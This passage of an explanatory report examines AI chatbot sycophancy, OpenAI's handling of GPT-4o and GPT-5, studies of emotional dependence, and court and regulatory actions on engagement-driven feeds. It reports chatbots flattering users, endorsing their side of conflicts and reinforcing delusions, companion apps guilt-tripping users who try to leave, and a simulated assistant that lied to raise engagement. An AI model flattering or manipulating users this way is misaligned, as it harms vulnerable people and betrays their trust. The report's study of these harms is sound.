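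The researchers then ran three experiments on 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. The sycophantic one endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots. The table shows how people who received sycophantic replies differed from the others on a seven-point scale.

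| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

"Repair" means apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smallest in the live chats, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own conflicts, but willingness to repair still fell by about 10%. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

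People also preferred the advice that made them less willing to apologise. They rated its quality 9 to 15% higher. In the first and third experiments, they trusted the sycophantic model 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. Many called the model "objective" or "fair". People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

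Sycophantic advice raises both users' approval and their willingness to return, so a company would see no sign of a problem in either metric. By contrast, when companion apps pleaded with users not to leave, people said they would be more likely to quit, which gave companies that tracked retention some reason to stop.

The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral reply, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would have been without advice. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants who declined to apologise may have been right.

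The return figures also reflect intentions that people stated after a single conversation. Real users did come back to HH more often, which is consistent with those figures, but HH differed from the other candidates in many ways, so we can't attribute its popularity to flattery alone.

### Heavy use and worse outcomes

OpenAI had begun studying ChatGPT's emotional effects before the April 2025 update. In 2024 it gave the chatbot a more humanlike voice, and some outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when their tests ended. That autumn the company worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on two studies: an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions and a four-week trial with 981 adults. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* summarises both.

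The analysis found few signs of emotional involvement in the great majority of conversations. It was concentrated in a small group of heavy users, who were more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab point out that effects on a group this small may disappear in platform-wide averages. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would have trouble seeing these effects, as it would the effects on the 2% of gameable users in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

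The trial compared three formats (text, an engaging voice and a neutral voice) and also compared personal conversations with impersonal ones. The engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than text or the neutral voice. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, less emotional dependence on the chatbot. The clearest pattern was that, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who spent the most time with the chatbot fared worst on average, both mentally and socially.

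The trial can't establish that heavy use harmed participants, because the researchers controlled features such as the voice but let participants decide how long to use ChatGPT each day. Lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Suppose 200 of 1,000 participants were already lonely and used it for 20 minutes a day, while the other 800 used it for five. At the end of the month, the heavy users would be lonelier than the light users even if ChatGPT had affected nobody.

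Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would help, but not enough. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also start talking to ChatGPT for hours. The influence could also run both ways, with loneliness leading people to use ChatGPT and that use replacing time with friends.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary people's hours of use at random, as Allcott and colleagues did by paying some participants to use social media less. They would also have to repeat the study on later models, because this trial took place months before GG and HH.

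### "Healthy engagement" and the 5% goal

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company wants to help users thrive and reach their goals. She said it also watches whether they return, because this shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

Usefulness is surely one reason people return, but habit and flattery can also bring them back. As with Kuaishou's video app, the company would need a separate measure of whether people were better off.

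Some employees had worried about this for years. In 2020 OpenAI let Replika build its companions on an early language model, and staff argued about whether that was safe for emotionally vulnerable people. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the model and found that it sometimes answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with detailed, disturbing guidance. Krueger said that the later harm to users had been foreseen.

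After the April update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to invite willing users to try some models early. It also committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This last promise matters most for choosing among candidate models, because it lets staff reject a model on their own judgement even if users return to it more often. Its value depends on whether managers act on it when a popular model makes their own testers uneasy.

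In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and an October update was meant to help it recognise distress and calm the conversation. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks in long sessions. OpenAI started searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, and parents could receive alerts if their children described plans to hurt themselves.

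Outside tests support the claim that GPT-5 was safer. Common Sense Media, a group that assesses technology for children, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University and found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. This is a serious gap because many of the people in the Times's cases had talked to ChatGPT for hours a day. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

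The company also estimated how many people might need this protection. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them would have had symptoms without ChatGPT.

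Many users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he also said in the announcement that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

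The target put the staff who had just made ChatGPT less validating under pressure to win back people who had liked the validation. It doesn't show that OpenAI set out to make the chatbot sycophantic again, because the company could have reached the target with faster answers or by attracting new customers.

That same month Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users can now choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This may be a reasonable compromise, because a setting chosen in advance is probably better evidence of what someone wants than a thumbs-up after a compliment. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, warm wording had no significant effect on how people judged the dispute, but telling them they were right had a large one. A chatbot can therefore sound friendly without telling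 people they are right, provided its developer measures the two separately.

### GPT-4o's retirement and the position in late 2026

The pressure to grow continued. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and, as Nolan (2025) reports, postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* lists the priorities as personalisation, speed, reliability and the range of questions ChatGPT can handle. Turley wanted ChatGPT to feel "more intuitive and personal". According to The Decoder, Altman told employees early in 2026 that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month.

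None of these priorities mentions approval or time spent, and faster, more reliable answers are good for users. Personalisation is riskier. OpenAI had found that a chatbot's memory of the user sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a general effect. In 2026 Meta, a rival of OpenAI, described how it had tested successive versions of its AI characters for their effect on engagement.

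OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some of them objected strongly, complaining that the newer GPT-5.2 had guardrails that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. One wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. A campaign called #keep4o rejected the description of the model as "excessively flattering" and said that people relied on it for professional, creative and clinical stability.

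The problem of changed preferences is acute with these users. Their attachment may show that GPT-4o gave them something valuable, or that months of validation had made them want more of it. Their wish to keep the model is compatible with both explanations. The group's size is also a poor guide to how many people GPT-4o had affected, because by then it was no longer the default and users had to seek it out.

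Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, found similar disagreement in 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users still complained of flattery after GPT-5 arrived. One user with health anxiety said it agreed with everything and supplied illness statistics that made the anxiety worse. Other users, especially those dealing with trauma or isolation, deliberately sought affirmation and found it helpful.

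The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the posts can't show how common the behaviour was. Users' impressions are also unreliable. One person remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and dated the sycophancy to after May, almost the reverse of OpenAI's account.

Systematic tests such as Cheng and colleagues' are more trustworthy, but they go out of date quickly. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, so their 49% figure may be too high or too low for the chatbots of late 2026. Newer evidence concerns a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026 with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. By October, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), Common Sense Media had found that some of the protections did not work as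 intended. The group urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

Many other lawsuits followed the Raine family's. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that in February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another case, over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

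Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states present the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and dependency. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

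The April update supports part of the states' argument, because OpenAI did launch a sycophantic model that had done well on user metrics. But the post-mortem describes the sycophancy as unintended, and a court may have to decide how much the company knew. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that in late 2026 the families in San Francisco were still finding out whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible.

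## Courts and regulators on engagement-driven design, 2025 to 2026

The cases against OpenAI are still early, but older lawsuits over social media feeds reached verdicts and settlements in 2026. A court or regulator that finds a feed harmful can require the company to change what the feed maximises, or it can leave the objective alone and limit the effects, for instance by capping teenagers' hours on the app. So far American courts have mostly limited the effects, even where a judge blamed engagement-driven design for the harm.

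### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. The case led to two trials on different questions. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court describes both in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

The jury trial, which ended in March 2026, was about whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms. To count the violations, jurors estimated how many New Mexicans under 18 had used the platforms but would not have if they had been properly informed of the alleged risks. They settled on 75,000. This figure doesn't measure how many children the platforms harmed. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million.

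Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the second trial without a jury to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. On 6 August 2026 he ruled that it had. He adopted an analogy from Meta's lawyers, in which the platforms are a factory and the posts and advertisements are its product. The psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children are the factory's pollution, which a court can order the owner to clean up without closing the factory.

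Much of the evidence concerned engagement. In an internal presentation from June 2023, Meta's staff wrote that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". An earlier presentation included a diagram with arrows from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. Another, from 2022, reported that 18.3% of Instagram's teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use over one week. The judge found that Meta had designed features to optimise engagement and that these features "were and are harmful to teenagers".

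Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on algorithms, testified that Meta had alternatives. It could have optimised for educational goals, asked users more often what they value, or given less weight to impulsive reactions. It could also have measured long-term value instead of relying on the very short experiments that he found were common practice at Meta. Any of these would have changed the feed's objective.

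The judge ordered none of them. He told Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment, and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, across Facebook and Instagram. Meta must also stop sending them most push notifications at night and during school hours, and hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them. The 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users who use it most spend at least 290 minutes a day on it, so the limit would cut their use by more than a third.

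One part of the order does restrict a recommender directly, by barring Meta from ever recommending a minor's account to an adult who has no connection with the minor, however much engagement the recommendation would bring. In 2019, Meta's staff found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. The recommender can still maximise engagement with everything else it suggests.

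Meta said it would appeal. The company has no deadline for introducing the new measures, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026).

### Why the judge left the algorithm alone

The judge refused to order changes to the algorithm because he found the State's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and thought that granting them would interfere with Meta's business as much as putting a factory into receivership. The changes would also affect how the platforms display posts, which he thought would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

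He chose not to restrict autoplay or infinite scroll because of the same legal risks, and because Meta's competitors also use these features. Restricting only Meta could have damaged the company unreasonably.

Some of these obstacles are easier to remove than others. New Mexico could have drafted more precise requests, and a legislature could regulate every company at once. But if the First Amendment protects a feed's ranking, a statute could fail for the same reason as a court order.

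The judge relied on education instead. For their first 30 days, new users under 18 must see daily screens on topics such as "rabbit holing" and how to reset the algorithm. This leaves teenagers to correct a feed that the court considers harmful to them, and few users have adopted optional tools in the past. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* cites internal Meta data showing that fewer than 2% of users adopted some safety tools and fewer than 1% of young American users were enrolled in parental supervision.

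### The Los Angeles verdict and the states' settlement

The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a combined $6 million against them, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The court later refused to overturn the verdict.

Damages could give a company a financial reason to change its feed, though they don't change it directly. A $6 million verdict is too small to do that alone, since Meta earned that much from advertising every 13 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. But thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and a thousand verdicts of that size would cost $6 billion.

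A larger case went to trial in a federal court in California on 18 August 2026. The states accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and of misleading the public about the risks. The parties settled after eight days of trial, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and that Texas has a separate settlement of more than $1 billion.

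The judge approved the main agreement the same day. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability, so the trial ended without a finding on whether its design had harmed anyone. PPC Land calculates that Meta will pay between $12.19 billion and $17.21 billion over ten years.

The settlement's restrictions resemble New Mexico's but are stricter in several ways:

| For users under 18 | New Mexico order | States' settlement |
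|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts it |
| Access at night | No restriction | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts it |
| Like counts | Hidden, unless a parent agrees | Hidden, unless a parent agrees |
| Autoplay | No change | Optional off switch |
| Personalised feed | No change | Optional chronological feed |
| Oversight | Meta reports twice a year | Independent auditor |

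The chronological feed is the only item in the table that replaces the engagement objective, and only for teenagers who choose it or whose parents require it. EPIC, a privacy organisation, considers the settlement an improvement but notes that the feed isn't the default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says the settlement leaves the algorithmic feed "largely untouched". It adds that Meta has offered a chronological feed in the European Union for years, without measurable evidence that young people became more satisfied or better off. Ordering posts by time removes the engagement objective but doesn't select for anything better, so this isn't surprising.

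A less noticed clause, which affects ranking more directly, requires Meta to keep interrupting repeated exposure to posts that are acceptable individually but may be harmful in large numbers, such as those about muscular physiques or personal weight loss. This limits how the feed can raise engagement, though Meta says it already interrupts such exposure on Instagram.

### How a time limit changes the incentive

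A time limit can weaken the incentive to keep someone scrolling, even if the feed's objective stays the same. Suppose a sensational feed would keep a teenager scrolling for three hours a day and a calmer feed for two and a half. With a two-hour limit, both feeds get two hours, so the sensational one no longer has an advantage in time spent. But if the teenager would otherwise spend 90 minutes on the sensational feed and 60 on the calmer one, the advantage is still half an hour. The limit therefore most reduces the incentive to keep the heaviest users scrolling. It doesn't stop a feed from showing more upsetting posts to get more comments within the two hours.

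The settlement's time limit also excludes time spent messaging or watching videos of at least 22 minutes. PPC Land notes that this encourages Meta to move teenagers towards longer videos. The agreement forbids Meta to suggest a long video once someone has reached the limit, but not during the two hours before. The limit could thus produce a new kind of specification gaming, in which recorded time falls while total time hardly changes. Meta must report the excluded time to supervising parents, who might notice the difference.

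The settlement is meant to solve the competition problem that troubled the New Mexico judge. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent restrictions, the limit falls to one hour per app and two hours across Meta's apps, and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. About $5 billion of the payments also depends on these competitors. Critics cited in AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* call this "regulatory capture via litigation". The arrangement does give Meta a say in its rivals' rules, but teenagers may switch to another app if the limits cover only two.

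### The European Commission's findings on TikTok

European regulators have been more willing to challenge the feed itself. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke this law. According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Commission said that constantly rewarding users with new content through infinite scroll could push them into "autopilot mode".

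The Commission suggested that TikTok change the app's design or risk a fine of up to 6% of the global turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them.

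In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender systems. In November it returned to TikTok with *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, which concerns the recommender's "rabbit hole effect", meaning that it may keep drawing people towards more of the same harmful material. The February finding was still preliminary then.

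In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) says the November finding closely matches research by Amnesty International, which documented how TikTok's feed can lead children who engage with videos about mental health to depressive and suicidal content. Dittmer argues for binding rules on design instead of quick fixes.

If the Commission confirms its view of the recommender, TikTok might have to change how it ranks videos, but it could also comply by adding breaks between similar videos while still ranking for engagement. The Commission does not have to decide whether the feed makes people ill, because a platform can break the law by failing to assess a serious risk properly, even if nobody has measured how often the harm occurs.

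### California's feed law and the free-speech objection

California's Senate Bill 976 restricts feeds more directly than either American remedy against Meta. It prohibits platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term broadly means a feed that selects or ranks posts using information about the user.

This restriction removes information from the recommender but doesn't change its objective. A feed that showed every teenager the country's most-clicked videos would apparently still be legal. But the restriction would prevent some kinds of manipulation. The simulated political feed that learned to polarise its users first had to infer each user's leaning, which it couldn't have done without data on individuals.

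Meta challenged California's law in November 2025, arguing that its restrictions on personalised feeds violate the First Amendment (Meta, 2025). In its complaint, the company says people use its services to discuss politics, health and social issues, and quotes California's description of such sites as "an important tool for communication and information sharing". On 5 August 2026, a federal judge ruled that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech. The next day, however, the judge in the New Mexico case refused to order changes to Meta's algorithm, partly because he thought doing so would probably violate the First Amendment.

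The disagreement is partly about whether a feed is the company's own speech. Social media companies can argue that choosing and ordering posts is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of stories for its front page. The opposing argument is that a company expresses no opinion when its program shows each person whatever they are most likely to click.

A company that calls its ranking its own speech strengthens its First Amendment defence but may weaken its protection under Section 230, which covers only other people's content. The New Mexico judgment cites a federal appeals court ruling that allowed some claims against TikTok because its algorithm was the platform's own "expressive activity".

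Settlements avoid the free-speech question because the company consents. Some critics of the Meta settlement object to this, saying that legislators could never have imposed some of its terms.

### Companion chatbots and vague definitions

California's Senate Bill 243, which became law in October 2025, shows how hard it is to prohibit engagement tactics in general terms. An earlier version would have required operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Legislators removed this clause, which addressed the engagement objective itself, before passing the bill. The final law limits the effects of that objective by requiring operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires reminders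 every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

The deleted clause was broad. Better answers also encourage people to use a chatbot more, so an operator could hardly tell which improvements were illegal. A narrower law could list specific acts, such as making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, which De Freitas and colleagues identified in transcripts. This would be easier to enforce, but training a chatbot for engagement might produce a tactic that isn't on the list, as happened with the simulated booking assistant when a filter blocked its lies.

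New Mexico's judge specifically required Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. The states' settlement doesn't cover chatbots.

Regulators can also set precise numerical requirements. Within a year, any commercial age-checking method that Meta uses under the settlement must misclassify no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds as adults. A regulator could similarly require a feed to reach a minimum score in surveys of its users. The company would then have a reason to maximise the survey score, so an independent body would have to run the survey and change the questions from time to time.

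### Legal findings and scientific evidence of cause

The New Mexico court held Meta partly responsible for teenagers' mental health problems and explained its reasons in detail. Zachary Ward, an expert for the State, analysed a 2023 survey of the state's students and reviewed earlier research. Ward estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media.

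The judgment also reports that high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. If social media caused the entire difference, it would account for 0.36/1.36, or about 26%, of the cases among the frequent users. But as with loneliness and ChatGPT, depression could be causing the heavy use. Ward adjusted for other factors recorded in the survey, which helps, but one survey can't establish which came first.

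Experiments are better evidence. Jean Twenge, another of the State's experts, testified that people who reduce or give up social media in experiments become less lonely and depressed. But in one such experiment, Allcott and colleagues found no significant change in depression.

Meta's experts said the studies don't definitively establish that social media harms mental health. The judge thought the experts had considered too little of the evidence, and preferred to weigh the surveys, experiments, internal documents and doctors' testimony together. He also had to apply a legal test that requires less than scientific certainty. A cause need not be the only explanation for a harm, but it must be "reasonably connected as a significant link". Even without the statistical estimates, he concluded that harm was a "highly probable result" of Meta's practices.

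This is sensible for a court, which has to decide the case on the evidence available. But the ruling interprets existing studies, so it isn't an additional scientific result.

Even if Ward's estimates are right, they are for social media as a whole. In 2024, half of American teenagers used Instagram every day, 57% used TikTok every day and 73% used YouTube every day. The estimates also don't separate the effect of ranking for engagement from the effects of bullying, lost sleep or contact with strangers, any of which could continue if posts were ranked differently. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of technology, told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence for each design feature will be weaker when the features are "[t]ested one by one", because the combination matters most for children.

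The New Mexico order requires Meta to keep its data available to outside researchers and lets university oversight boards decide who qualifies. It does not require Meta to test different rankings on comparable groups of teenagers, which would show how much the ranking objective contributes to any harm.
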